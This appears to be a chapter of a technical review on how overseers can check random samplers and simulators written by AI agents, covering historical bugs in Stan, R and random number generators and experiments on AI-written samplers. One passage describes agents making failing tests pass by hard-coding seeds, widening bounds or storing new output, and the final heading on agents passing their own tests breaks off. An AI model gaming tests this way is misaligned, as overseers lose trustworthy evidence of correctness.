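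The theorem may also rest on assumptions that the program does not meet. Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, stresses that a checked theorem is conditional on its stated hypotheses. His Lean code includes an audit of axioms, the statements that the code assumes without proof. An overseer should ask an agent for the same audit, since one unsuitable axiom could make any theorem provable.

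The overseer can skip the proof but has to closely read the statement being proved. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a ten-step procedure that uses Dafny, a language with built-in verification. A person reviews the verification target, and a language model does most of the remaining work.

A proof that an MCMC algorithm leaves the target distribution unchanged does not show that the chain converges to it, because a chain that never moves also leaves the target unchanged. *LazyHMC* (2026) proves this property for its algorithms, notes that it does not guarantee convergence, and measures mixing by experiment. Even a proof of convergence may not show how many steps the user needs.

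### Floating-point arithmetic

Proofs often use real numbers, while most programs use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. A common way to draw from an exponential distribution is to calculate −ln U, where U is uniform between 0 and 1. If U is a multiple of 2⁻⁵³, the largest finite result is about 36.7 and the next largest is about 36.0. Values that large should occur less than once in a quadrillion draws, so most simulations are unaffected.

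Gaps between the values that a noise sampler can produce can expose private data. If a program adds noise to a secret count and publishes the result with all its digits, an attacker can subtract each possible count and check whether the sampler could have produced the remainder. If only one count passes, the attacker knows the secret, even though a histogram of the noise would look perfect. De Medeiros and colleagues credit Mironov with demonstrating this danger of floating-point noise in 2012, and report that researchers have since exploited it in several attacks.

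SampCert avoids rounding by using only whole numbers and fractions. Proving a floating-point sampler correct in the same way would be difficult, because its exact output distribution usually has no simple formula. Measuring its total variation distance from an ideal continuous distribution does not help either. That distance is always 1, because the program has finitely many possible outputs and a continuous distribution gives them a combined probability of zero. The specification therefore has to state how much rounding is acceptable, and for what use.

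### Random bits and running code

The theorems about the Fast Dice Roller and Zar assume independent, fair random bits. If the execution environment sets the same seed at every call, as it apparently did for the Gemini models described earlier, even a verified sampler will return the same value every time. Von Neumann's trick can correct a biased source by tossing twice, returning the first result if the two differ, and otherwise starting again. It works for any constant bias, but only if the tosses are independent.

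The program that runs may also differ from the one in the proof. Christensen and colleagues give this as a drawback of methods that first build a mathematical model of a program. SampCert keeps the difference small. One way to run its samplers adds only 57 lines of unverified C++, including a function that reads random bytes from the operating system. But Lean gives no formal guarantee about the compiled program, and the printed C++ function does not check whether the read succeeded, so if it failed, which is rare, the sampler would use whatever value was in memory. For its own products, Amazon translates the samplers into Dafny and then into Python, so correctness in those products depends on the translation.

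The gap is wider in Corenflos's paper. In his proofs, certain positions in the list of candidates are chosen at random, while most of his experiments fix them to save effort. Corenflos regards the two methods as equivalent, and their equivalence is common knowledge in the field, but the Lean proof does not cover it.

An agent could also omit a step when turning a verified formula into code. The forced move first proposes a different candidate j with probability pⱼ/(1 − pᵢ), then accepts it with probability min(1, (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − pⱼ)). If the code omitted the acceptance step, three candidates with correct probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would appear about 40%, 34% and 26% of the time. The Lean proof would remain valid because it concerns the formula. Tracing one step of the code from each of the three candidates would take six short runs and reveal the mistake.

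## Errors found in software people relied on

In December 2016, the developers of Stan warned users that several releases of the program had been drawing samples from slightly wrong distributions. A user had reported the error.

### Stan's narrow posteriors

Stan's default sampler simulates a rolling ball and picks a point on its path as each new draw. Version 2.10 changed how it picks that point. Bob Carpenter announced in *Stan 2.10 through 2.13 have broken samplers* that every version from 2.10 onward had slightly understated posterior variances. Gelman (2016) had asked about version 2.10's output on 20 July, in *The estimated Bayesian Fraction of Missing Information is*, so the fault lasted at least five months.

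Another developer added that the means were correct and that the bias would be noticeable only beyond thousands of effective draws, far more than the team usually recommended. He thought this was why the team had not caught it in any of their testing or applied work. With 1,000 effective draws from a bell-shaped posterior, the estimated variance has a standard error of about 4.5%, so a smaller bias is hard to distinguish from sampling error. R-hat would not have helped either, because every chain had the same fault.

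A long run on a bell curve with known variance would have been a good test. Detecting a 2% error would take the 74,000 effective draws calculated earlier, which Stan can produce quickly on such a simple target.

Carpenter first told users that version 2.9 was the last one that worked and suggested going back to it. In *Old NUTS?*, a user named Sebastian asked for the 2.9 sampler to be a permanent option, and a developer replied that it contained one of the same two bugs. Going back would therefore have removed only one of them, and comparing the two versions could have missed the bug they shared.

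Stan 2.14 fixed the sampler and added two tests for those particular bugs. Someone in the forum discussion had asked for a broader test of the whole program on models with known answers. The narrower tests protect against the same bugs returning, but they might miss a different mistake with the same effect on the variance.

### A formula copied for twelve years

Andrieu and Doucet published a sampler in 1999 that estimates how many pure tones a noisy signal contains. A "birth" move adds a tone, a "death" move removes one, and an acceptance ratio is supposed to keep the two in balance. Roodaki, Bect and Fleury showed in *Note on the computation of the Metropolis-Hastings ratio for Birth-or-Death moves* (2011) that the published ratio for a birth was too small by a factor of k + 1, where k is the current number of tones, so with three tones in the model the sampler used a quarter of the correct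 ratio.

The mistake arose because the original derivation adds a new tone at the end of a list but removes one from a random position, so a birth cannot always reverse a death. For example, a death can turn the list A, B, C into B, C, but no birth can turn it back, because the new A would go at the end. If births instead insert the tone at a random position in a list of k tones, the chance of choosing that position is 1/(k + 1), which cancels the chance that a death picks that tone. The published formula included only the chance that a death picks the tone.

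The wrong ratio has the same effect as changing the prior for the number of tones. The intended Poisson prior is proportional to Λᵏ/k!, but the sampler behaved as if the prior were proportional to Λᵏ/(k!)². If Λ is 5, the prior mean falls from 5 to about 2, and the prior probability of five or more tones falls from 56% to 1.5%. Strong data can outweigh this, but when Roodaki and colleagues simulated 100 signals with three tones of similar frequency, the wrong ratio clearly shifted the estimates towards fewer tones.

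Roodaki and colleagues list 14 later papers with the same mistake, including work on polyphonic music, landmine detection and brain imaging. The mistake had been in the literature for 12 years. Geneticists had made a very similar one, which went uncorrected for more than five years until two of them fixed it in 2004. The two noted that incorrect analyses can give quite reasonable-looking results.

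A reviewer who compared the code with the 1999 paper would have found a match, and an AI agent that looked up the formula could find the wrong version in 15 papers. The check therefore has to start from the model itself, as the exact tests of Gandy and Scott do. With 1,000 replications, both tests rejected the faulty sampler in the first round. The p-value was 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ for the two-sample test, right at the threshold for rejection in that round, and 2 × 10⁻¹⁷³ for the rank test. When Gandy and Scott replaced the intended prior with the accidental one, the faulty sampler passed. The corrected sampler passed with the intended prior and failed with the accidental one.

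Gandy and Scott already knew about the error, and they tested the quantity it distorts most directly, the number of tones. But that number is also the sampler's main result, so a tester unaware of the error would probably have chosen it too.

Replacing the likelihood with a constant gives a check that needs even less computation. The data then have no effect, so the number of tones should follow its prior. With Λ = 5, a dozen independent draws would usually be enough to tell a mean of 2 from a mean of 5.

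### R's random integers

The `sample` function in R, a programming language for statistics, picks items at random. Before version 3.6, it multiplied a random number between 0 and 1 by the number of items, m, and rounded down. In *Random problems with R*, Ottoboni and Stark (2018) pointed out that for m up to about two billion, the random number has at most 2³² possible values, which usually do not divide evenly among m items. The three-card shuffle has the same problem because its 27 sequences do not divide evenly among six orders.

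With a million items, each item is selected by either 4,294 or 4,295 of the possible values. The total variation distance from uniform is about 0.000007, too small for any practical test of the outputs to detect. The bias grows with the number of items, and Ottoboni and Stark calculate that some items could be almost twice as likely to be selected as others when there are just under 2³¹ items (about two billion).

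Boettiger (2018), in *Bias in R's random integers?*, raised the problem on the R developers' mailing list. Duncan Murdoch, a statistician, replied that the analysis seemed correct but that R was unlikely to change its default, because old results would become harder to reproduce. To make the bias visible, he set m, the number of integers to draw from, to two-fifths of 2³², or about 1.7 billion. The 2³² possible random values would then be divided unevenly, with two and three going to alternate integers. A million draws gave 399,850 even numbers and 600,150 odd ones.

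As in an earlier example, half the numbers come up 20% too often and the other half 20% too rarely, so a tester who thinks of counting even numbers needs only 367 draws to detect the bias. Counting matching pairs would take about 5.6 million draws, which is still feasible. Choosing m is harder, because adding or removing an item or two changes the pattern drastically.

It is unclear whether the bias ever affected anyone's research. Murdoch doubted that it had been detectable in any simulation not designed to show it. Stark answered that it could matter when researchers use random permutations to estimate very small p-values, but he gave no example of an incorrect published result. Murdoch later found many other values of m with visible bias and began to change his mind. The R Project (2019) announced the new default and credited Murdoch with contributing the patch. Users can still select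 the old method.

The new method builds integers directly from random bits and discards any that are too large. Luke Tierney, who wrote an early version of the change, said in a message quoted by Müller (2019), in *bias issue in sample() (PR 17494)*, that he had also applied it to the code for sampling with unequal weights. Less than two weeks later, Berry (2019), in a message titled *bug*, reported that R's development version ignored the weights whenever there were more than 200. In his example, 201 of 999 items should have received practically all of 10,000 draws, but the other 798 items received 8,042.

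The correction probably caused this error. According to R's documentation, weighted sampling switches to Walker's alias method when there are more than 200 reasonably probable values. A common form of that method uses the whole-number part of a random number to pick an item and the fractional part to determine whether to keep it or switch to a partner, which is how the weights take effect. A function that returns only whole numbers always leaves a fractional part of zero, so the program would keep every item it picked and the output would be uniform, as Berry observed.

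Tierney (2019) replied to *bug* that he had fixed the problem in the development version. The original bias was invisible for most inputs, but a few dozen draws would have exposed the new one in a test with more than 200 weights. An overseer who asks an agent to correct a subtle error should also rerun the crude tests, on inputs that reach every branch of the changed code.

### Generators that passed the standard tests

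A correctly written sampler can still give wrong answers because of its pseudorandom generator. Physicists often simulate the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. They can calculate the exact average energy for a two-dimensional grid but not for a three-dimensional one. Science News' *The Bias of Random-Number Generators* recounts how Alan Ferrenberg, who wanted to simulate the three-dimensional model, first tested his program in two dimensions and got the wrong answer. He got much closer with a different generator that was known to have defects.

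Ferrenberg, Landau and Wong (1992), in *Monte Carlo simulations*, reported that random number generators biased the results of the Wolff algorithm, a fast method that flips whole clusters of magnets at once. According to Murdoch's summary (1993) in *Re: Nonrandom Random Numbers?*, they tested five generators on a 16 × 16 grid, with five to ten runs of ten million updates each. Four of the five gave biased results with the Wolff algorithm. The errors were only about one part in 10,000, but they were 3 to 100 standard errors in size.

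One of the four was R250, which physicists had used since 1981. In *Hidden Errors in Simulations and the Quality of Pseudorandom Numbers*, Vattulainen, Kankaala and colleagues had run a range of statistical tests on it without finding any particular weakness, though they did find correlated bits when they used a poor generator to produce its starting values.

*Analysis of Random Number Generators Using Monte Carlo Simulation* (Coddington, 1993) reports a larger comparison, with 25 runs for each combination of generator and algorithm. The table shows how many standard errors the simulated specific heat (a measure of how much the energy varies) was from the exact value. A difference of more than 3.3 standard errors counted as a failure.

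| Generator | Updates of the whole grid per run | Wolff | Metropolis | Swendsen–Wang |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R250 | 1 million | −70.1 | 0.2 | −2.3 |
| Subtract-with-carry | 1 million | 13.5 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| CONG, an older type with known defects | 10 million | −0.8 | 4.9 | −2.9 |
| RANECU, two generators combined | 50 million (10 million for Swendsen–Wang) | 1.5 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

The random number generator R250 appears to work well with the Metropolis algorithm but performs very badly with Wolff's, while another generator, CONG, has the opposite weakness. Testing the generator alone, or the algorithm with a different generator, could therefore miss errors that occur when the two are used together.

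Mertens and Bauke (2004) explain the failure in *Entropy of pseudo-random-number generators*. The Wolff algorithm uses random numbers to accept or reject neighbouring magnets as it grows a cluster, and it stops when it runs out of candidates. A cluster therefore tends to end after an unusually large number of rejections. This is normal, but it causes errors with R250 because that generator makes each new number by combining the ones 103 and 250 places earlier, setting each new bit to 1 only if the two old bits differ.

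Suppose a first bit of 1 means rejection and should appear half the time. If both old numbers come from the end of a cluster, each might have a 60% chance of starting with 1. The new number then has a 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% chance of starting with 1, so the algorithm rejects too few magnets and the clusters grow too large. The simulation picks out these stretches of the sequence, while a standard test of the whole sequence does not.

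The worst generators Coddington tested usually failed within about an hour on a 1993 workstation. The small grid was a more sensitive test than a large one. R250's error in the specific heat was 70 standard errors on the small grid but only nine on a 128 × 128 grid with a similar standard error for the energy. Each of the longer runs with RAND, a standard C generator, used up the generator's whole sequence, so different runs used similar numbers and their results agreed more closely than they should have by chance. Coddington caught this because he checked for too little variation as well as too much.

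Coddington recommends running a simulation with at least two very different random number generators when the exact answer is unknown. It is easy to ask an agent to do this, and the check is especially useful after the agent has replaced an algorithm with a faster one, because the generator may have been adequate for the old algorithm but not the new.

### Tests that keep old errors in place

Correcting R's `sample` function also meant that some tests of correct code would fail. Paul Gilbert, who maintains R packages, pointed out in the mailing-list discussion that package tests often compare new results with stored ones. Maintainers would have to store new results or set their tests to use the old generator. Many of his own tests still used a generator that R calls "Buggy Kinderman-Ramage". It had several approximation errors, and R keeps it only so that people can reproduce old results.

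Such tests can show that a package still behaves as it did before, even if they use a faulty generator. Like the fixed-seed tests described earlier, they cannot check whether the output follows the correct distribution.

Loose bounds like those Xia found can also hide an old error. Suppose a test of Stan had used 1,000 effective draws and accepted any variance within 10% of the correct value. A correct sampler would have passed 97.5% of the time, and one whose variance was 2% too small about 96% of the time.

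An agent told to make a failing test pass can hard-code the random seed, widen the bounds or store the new output as the expected one. Each change may be legitimate but can also hide a real error. An overseer should review these edits separately from the rest of the code and ask how often the changed test would still catch a planted error.

### Errors that nobody noticed

These cases do not show how often samplers are wrong, because errors that nobody noticed were never recorded. Europhysics News (1993) similarly observed that confidence in random number generators rested mainly on the absence of counterexamples. Ferrenberg found his error because he first tried a problem with a known answer. If he had gone straight to three dimensions, he might have published the wrong result.

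The records also understate how long errors last, because they include only errors that somebody eventually found, such as those that lasted five months in Stan and 12 years in the tone-counting sampler. Errors that are still hidden could be much older.

Popular software also has many users who can notice errors, while most AI-written code does not. Thousands of people used Stan, and one of them noticed that the variances were too small. A sampler that an agent writes for a single analysis may have one user, who runs it once and never compares its output with anything. Its errors could be more common than those in Stan or R and still never appear in a bug report. Measuring how many errors a check misses requires knowing how many there were, which usually means adding them on purpose.

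## Experiments with AI-written samplers and simulators

Xu and colleagues planted errors in probabilistic programs to measure how many faults statistical checks miss. They wrote 20 pairs of programs, each a correct model and a faulty version of it, and ran every pair on ten simulated datasets, for a total of 200 tests covering 14 kinds of fault. Every faulty program ran and returned results of the right shape.

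Almost all the faults were misspecifications. One program used a Poisson distribution for counts that vary more than a Poisson allows, and another left out a variable that affects the outcome. The programs used a standard library for sampling, so they contained hardly any sampling code that could be wrong.

### What caught the planted errors

The combined check has three parts:

1. Simulate new datasets from the fitted model and compare them with the real data on the mean, standard deviation, maximum and number of zeros. The program fails if a real value lies in the most extreme 1% at either end. This is called a *posterior predictive check*.
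2. Look at the sampler's diagnostics. The program fails if R-hat is 1.05 or more, or if there are more than 15 divergent transitions.
3. Calculate the average log density that the fitted model gives to data held back from the fit. The program fails if this is more than 0.15 below the correct program's score.

In the earlier example of a clinic with an average of ten patients a day and a variance of forty, datasets simulated from a fitted Poisson model would have a standard deviation of about 3.2. The real data have a standard deviation of 6.3, so the program would fail the first part.

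| Check | Faulty programs caught | Correct programs failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation-based calibration (SBC) alone | 5% | 5% |
| Sampler diagnostics alone | 6% | 2% |
| Posterior predictive check alone | 56% | 0% |
| Held-out score alone, against the correct program | 59% | 0% |
| Posterior predictive check, diagnostics and SBC | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus the held-out score of an ordinary regression | 68% | 2% |
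| The same, plus the best held-out score from a small library of models | 78% | 2% |
| All three parts, with the correct program | 88% | 2% |

The realistic figures are 62% to 78%, because an overseer who already had the correct program could just use it. The 78% figure may be optimistic for unusual models, because the correct programs in the benchmark are mostly textbook models, which a library of standard models is likely to match closely.

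SBC did no better than chance, as expected, because it generates its data from the program's own model. A program that fits a Poisson model correctly therefore gives uniform ranks, even if the real counts vary far more than a Poisson allows. Adding SBC to the posterior predictive check and the diagnostics left the detection rate at 62%. The benchmark has almost no implementation errors, so these results are weak evidence about how well SBC finds them.

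The combined check often missed two kinds of fault. It caught 56% of programs that treated a changing variance as constant, and 26% of programs with a wrong formula for turning a prediction into a probability or a rate. A competent programmer could spot the wrong formula by reading the code, so reading and statistical testing complement each other here. Xu and colleagues excluded some model types for which the sampler failed even on the correct program, and they note that the 2% false-alarm rate is therefore a lower bound.

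The limit of 0.15 on the held-out score allows large errors. If the true distribution is normal with variance σ² and the program's differs only in having variance rσ², the expected loss is ½(ln r + 1/r − 1). This reaches 0.15 only when the program's variance is about half or 2.4 times the correct value. A 2% error in the variance gives an expected loss of 0.0001. The posterior predictive check may catch some of the errors that this limit allows, but the benchmark measures detection of large faults.

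### Programs that AI models wrote from scratch

Planted errors may differ from the ones AI models make. Xu and colleagues therefore gave nine models neutral descriptions of statistical tasks, without naming a suitable distribution, and collected 45 programs from each. Depending on the model, 74% to 100% of the programs ran. The share of running programs that were misspecified ranged from 15% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 47% for OpenAI's much older GPT-4o-mini. Gemini-3.1-pro was the only model whose programs all ran, and 24% of them were misspecified.

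Each dataset came from a known process with a correct program, so the held-out score could be used to identify the wrong programs. Some of the errors were reasonable choices given what the model had been told, because nobody can tell from a neutral description that counts will be unusually variable. An agent that could plot the data before choosing a distribution might do better.

Xu and colleagues' unit tests caught none of the misspecified programs because the tests checked only that a program compiled, ran and returned finite numbers of the right shape. A unit test that compared the variance of simulated counts with the real variance could have caught the Poisson error.

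### How feedback affects repair

Xu and colleagues also gave the programs back to AI models for up to three rounds of repair, with different kinds of feedback:

| Feedback to the AI model | Planted errors repaired | Errors in AI-written programs repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Results of the statistical checks, in plain language | 46% | 84% |
| Code review by another language model | not tested | 71% |
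| A general checklist for Bayesian modelling | not tested | 63% |
| "The model may be misspecified" | 36% | 46% |
| Summary of the data, and a report that all tests pass | not tested | 46% |
| "All checks pass" | 27% | 36% |

The first column pools 228 attempts, some by very weak models, on errors that are invisible in the code. The second pools 98 misspecified programs from seven stronger models, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

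Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 that all checks had passed made it less likely to repair the program. In three attempts at each of four planted errors, it made nine repairs (75%) when told that the model might be wrong, three (25%) when told that all checks had passed, and twelve (100%) when given the statistical results. GPT-5.1 repaired 33%, 33% and 92% under the same three conditions.

Xu and colleagues count the message "the model may be misspecified" as no feedback, but it hints at a problem. Part of the gap between 36% and 27% could arise because this message raises doubt while the other removes it. The result is still relevant, because an agent that writes and runs its own shallow tests gives itself the same reassurance as the second message.

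The repair rates probably exceed what a user would get. The procedure, as Xu and colleagues describe it, stops as soon as the combined check accepts a program, and that check uses the correct program's score. A user without the correct program would not know which attempt to keep.

### AI4BayesCode

The programs in that benchmark left sampling to a library. In *AI4BayesCode* (Zou, Jiang and Chen, 2026), an AI agent builds the sampler. The user describes a model in ordinary language and confirms the formulas that the agent derives from it. The agent then splits the model into parts and assigns each to a ready-made sampling algorithm, so it mostly has to write the density for each part. It avoids Gibbs updates where it can, because they require algebra in which mistakes are hard to detect.

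The finished code has to pass three stages of checks, and the agent revises it after each failure, up to five attempts by default:

1. The code must compile.
2. The agent works through a list of 26 *semantic checks*. They ask, for example, whether each distribution has the right kind of parameter, whether every unknown gets updated, and whether changes of variable include the correction factor that was missing from the faulty gamma sampler described earlier.
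3. The sampler runs on one dataset simulated from the model. Two chains must agree, with R-hat below 1.05 and an acceptable effective sample size. The sampler also fails if two or more summaries of the data, such as the mean and standard deviation, fall outside 90% of the simulated values.

These runtime checks do not include SBC or a comparison with a known posterior. They are better at catching crashes, stuck chains and gross errors than a slightly wrong variance.

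Zou and colleagues tested the system on 136 models, using Claude Opus 4.7. Established software, mainly Stan, provided reference samplers for 133 of them. For each model, they simulated 100 datasets, ran one chain from the AI-written sampler and one from the reference on each dataset, and calculated the highest R-hat for any parameter. All 136 samplers passed the system's own checks within five attempts. The median R-hat was at most 1.01 for 135 models and 1.04 for the other, a model for inferring network structure.

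This agreement is evidence of correctness because the reference chains come from independent code. However, a shift of about a quarter of a posterior standard deviation can still stay within the limit of 1.01.

One result suggests a real difference below that limit. For a model of a time series with changing volatility (GARCH), the median R-hat was 1.0092, even though the two chains had effective sample sizes of about 5,800 and 9,800. If the chains differ in their means, the gap is about 0.23 standard deviations, or about 14 times the standard error. When the newer Claude Opus 5 wrote a sampler for the same model without the system, the median R-hat was 1.0002. The cause could be a mistake in the code or a different choice of prior. Zou and colleagues also report how often 95% intervals contained the true values, but a shift this size would lower that rate only from 95% to about 94.4%, which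 is too small a change to detect with 100 datasets.

A median over datasets can also hide occasional failures. Zou and colleagues repeated the experiment on 16 models with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For one of them, a model of counts with a smoothly varying rate, the median R-hat was 1.001, yet the AI-written sampler's 95% intervals contained the true values only 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the reference. Perhaps the chains agreed on most datasets and disagreed badly on the rest. An overseer should look at the worst datasets as well as the median.

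### Switching the checks off

To find out how much the checks contribute, Zou and colleagues turned off the semantic and runtime checks while the agent wrote five samplers for each of the 16 models. They then applied the checks to the finished code. Of the 80 samplers, 43 passed the semantic checks, and 28 of those also passed the runtime checks.

The other 52 did not necessarily sample the wrong distribution, because some semantic checks concern speed, documentation or fit with the rest of the system. One requires a comment justifying each Gibbs update, and another tests whether the code calculates slopes efficiently. Even a wrong slope often leaves the target distribution unchanged. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo then proposes worse moves, but it accepts or rejects them using the density itself, so the chain is slower but not biased. A runtime failure can also mean only that the chain mixes slowly.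 Three difficult models account for 11 of the 15 runtime failures.

Zou and colleagues compared samplers with reference chains only if the samplers had passed, so it is unknown how many failures were false alarms. A separate experiment suggests that many may have been. When Opus 4.7 wrote complete samplers for the same 16 models without the system, 12 of the 15 that had a reference agreed with it to within an R-hat of 1.01.

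The samplers that passed both stages and had a reference agreed with it to within an R-hat of 1.02, but Zou and colleagues warn that silent errors can remain after all the checks. They recommend using the system for exploratory work and, where possible, writing a second implementation in established software before relying on the results.

### Asking a model directly

In *When AI Gets It Wrong—and Then Gets It Right*, Górecki describes an early attempt to have ChatGPT write a sampler that draws pairs of linked random numbers. The first version returned the same number twice in every pair, a mistake anyone could see on a plot. The second version was also wrong, and ChatGPT wrote a correct sampler only after Górecki supplied the theory. By contrast, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a correct program to estimate a posterior by simulation, whose results differed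 from the right answer only by sampling noise.

Zou and colleagues tested direct requests more widely. They gave the 136 model descriptions to Claude and asked for a complete sampler in C++, with up to five retries if the code did not compile and no other checks:

| Method | No runnable sampler | R-hat of 1.01 or more | R-hat of 1.05 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI4BayesCode with Opus 4.7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
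| Direct request to Opus 4.7 | 2 | 23 | 11 |
| Direct request to Opus 5 | 0 | 7 | 3 |

Most of the improvement between the two direct requests came from using a newer model, Opus 5, which chose an efficient algorithm more often. Opus 4.7 tended to use simple Metropolis–Hastings steps that explored the distribution slowly.

Several of the high values therefore reflect slow mixing. Opus 4.7's sampler for a model of pilots' performance had an effective sample size of 2, which any user would notice. Its sampler for a model of how groups of dogs learn to avoid a shock is more worrying, because the sampler's own diagnostics would probably have looked acceptable. The effective sample size was at least 1,522 for every parameter, yet R-hat against the reference was 1.66, and the 95% intervals contained the true values only 36% of the time, compared with 94% for the reference.

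A high R-hat does not show which program is wrong. For the pilots model, R-hat between Opus 5's sampler and the reference was 1.02. The sampler had an effective sample size of about 13,000 and the reference only about 1,500, so the reference may be the less reliable of the two.

### Factory simulations that run but answer wrongly

Simulators raise a different problem because someone has to interpret the rules that determine the target distribution. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to build factory simulations from written descriptions. The 18 tasks ranged from a single machine to published production lines. The models used SimuLean, a simulator whose components the researchers had already tested.

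The researchers ran each agent's simulation and their own reference version 100 times. They accepted the agent's version only if a 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within 5% for output and machine use, and within 15% for queue lengths and waiting times. Unlike most tests in earlier sections, which pass a program unless there is evidence against it, this one requires evidence that the difference is small. Using too few runs therefore leads to rejection instead of a false pass.

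It compares only averages, so a simulation with the wrong day-to-day variation in output could pass. But errors in randomness often affect average waits too. In a simple queue with random arrivals, replacing exponential service times with fixed ones of the same mean halves the average wait.

Out of 243 attempts, 207 gave a valid simulation and six ran out of their token allowance. The other 30 built and ran without problems but gave wrong answers. SimuLean has an automatic check that builds each model and runs it briefly to look for errors and deadlocks, and it caught none of the 30:

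| Silent error | Attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Counted an operator as busy during breaks | 15 |
| Doubled a demand that had already been doubled | 9 |
| Used the wrong unit of time | 3 |
| Added a priority rule that was not in the description | 2 |
| Misread how a forklift handles goods | 1 |

None of these errors involves random number generation. All nine attempts at one task wrongly doubled the demand. The task description said that "demand has doubled" without making clear that the starting model already included the increase, so the specification is at least partly at fault.

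Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira then wrote eight checks of a simulation's behaviour. One uses *Little's law*, which states that the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time they spend in it. Together the checks caught 16 of the 30 silent errors and wrongly flagged 21 of the 207 valid models. One rule, that nobody works while their station is stopped, caught all 15 errors about breaks with no false alarms. The researchers wrote the checks after seeing the errors, so the detection rate may be lower on new ones. The checks flagged a model with the wrong time unit only because the test run was short. None of them can detect a model that is consistent but represents the wrong problem.

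They also planted 45 defects in correct models, such as wrong routes, distributions and capacities. The build-and-run check rejected four, the behavioural checks caught 11, and comparison with the reference caught 32. At least nine defects escaped all three because they changed the averages too little or affected quantities that nobody compared.

A clearer description can prevent an error that is hard to detect afterwards. Opus 5.5 also wrote simulations for six of the tasks from scratch with SimPy, a Python library. All 18 SimPy attempts were valid, compared with 15 of 18 in SimuLean, where all three failures came from the mistake about breaks. The SimPy instructions defined "busy" as working on a part, which almost ruled out that mistake.

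### When the reference is wrong

In a larger test, the same agent rebuilt a published simulation of a welding workshop. Its three SimPy versions all gave about 5.1 working days per product, about 6% more than the published model's 4.84. Agreement among programs written by one AI agent is normally weak evidence that they are correct, but here it led Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira to examine the published model, where they found that one task occupied the wrong crane. The corrected model gave 4.98 days, and nine new versions that the agent built from a corrected description came within 0.4% of that figure.

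Devoto, Melnikov and colleagues (2026) had a similar experience when they used AI agents to write programs that estimate how often particle collisions produce a given result. These programs average a formula over random points in up to 16 dimensions. In *From nested soft-collinear subtraction to NNLO QCD predictions with large language models*, the agents worked from a published general formula, and their programs were compared with a human-written one that had taken a year. The agents produced first versions in days and finished testing within a few weeks. One agent found a mistake in the published formula by checking how a result depended on a quantity that should hardly affect it.

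The agents that worked mostly alone also skipped a standard check. The programs exclude random points too close to places where the formula becomes infinite, and the agents did not check that the answer stayed the same when the exclusion limits changed, as it should. They had copied the limits from a program for a different process, and discovered the problem only because their results disagreed with those of a publicly available program.

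### Epidemics, populations and event logs

There is less evidence on epidemic simulators, and most of it concerns older AI models. *EpidemIQs* (2025) describes a team of AI agents that designs, runs and writes up epidemic studies, with a 79% success rate. In one trial, an agent wrote its own simulator for a contact network that changes over time, and the simulator updated people's states in the wrong order.

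For example, suppose Ann is infected and meets Ben, who also meets Cat. Each meeting passes on the infection with probability 0.5 per time step. Cat cannot be infected after one step, because Ben was healthy when the step began. But a program that updates Ben first and then uses his new state to update Cat will infect her in 25% of runs. If the program updates Cat first, its output is correct despite the mistake, so a test on one small network could miss it.

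*Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling* (2026) found that larger AI models tended to write simulators with implausible parameter values or unstable long-term behaviour, while smaller ones more often broke the structure of the epidemiological model. The larger models' faults are harder to see because the code has the right structure.

In *Can Large Language Models Implement Agent-Based Models?*, Fachada, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models a full specification of a predator–prey model, which simulates interacting individuals. They checked whether each Python version ran, then compared its output statistically with that of a validated version in NetLogo, a language for such simulations. Only some of the Python versions were faithful, even though the specification was far more detailed than most users would write.

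Randomness can also disappear when an agent must infer the rules from data. In *From Manufacturing Event Logs to Simulation* (2026), agents built three factory models from records of past production. One model replaced a choice between alternative machines with a fixed route. Another gave a 50% probability to steps that appeared in only some of the records, without evidence for that figure. A structured code review nevertheless confirmed that machines, failures and queues worked correctly. Comparing how often each route appears in the simulation and in the records would expose both faults.

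*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) distinguishes "loud" errors, which stop a simulation, from "silent" ones, which produce plausible results. It says that only inspecting the script can catch silent errors. That is too strong in general, since comparison with a reference revealed every silent error in the factory study. It may be true when no reference or known physical relationship is available.

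### Which faults each experiment could see

| Experiment | Errors | Source of truth | Faults it could see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues | Planted, and the AI models' own | Known correct programs and held-out data | Unsuitable models and badly stuck chains |
| Zou and colleagues | The AI models' own | Reference chains, mostly from Stan | Posteriors that differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation or more |
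| Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira | The AI models' own, and planted | Reference simulations | Averages wrong by more than 5% or 15% |
| Fachada and colleagues | The AI models' own | A validated NetLogo version | Differences in the simulated populations' statistics |
| Devoto and colleagues | The AI models' own | Human-written and public programs | Wrong collision rates |

The percentages in these experiments measure different things, so they cannot be combined into a single error rate for AI-written random code. Xu and colleagues may count a program as wrong even though it implements its model perfectly, and their test may pass a program with a faulty sampler. The experiments also cover different generations of models, and most of the planted-error results come from models that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have since surpassed. Such figures go out of date quickly, as when the number of disagreements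 fell from 23 with Opus 4.7 to seven with Opus 5.

All five experiments used fairly large tolerances or looked for large effects. None planted a small implementation error, such as 0.51 in place of 0.5, in an AI-written sampler and measured how often the available checks found it. A sampler whose variance is 2% too large could agree with its reference in all five.

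## AI systems as testers and reviewers of random code

An overseer without time to test every sampler could ask a second AI system to do it. Most studies of AI testers and reviewers use deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input, so one output can show an error. A tester of random code must also choose a statistic, a number of draws and a threshold. Good results on deterministic code are therefore only indirect evidence that an AI system can test a sampler.

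### How agents pass their own tests with wrong code

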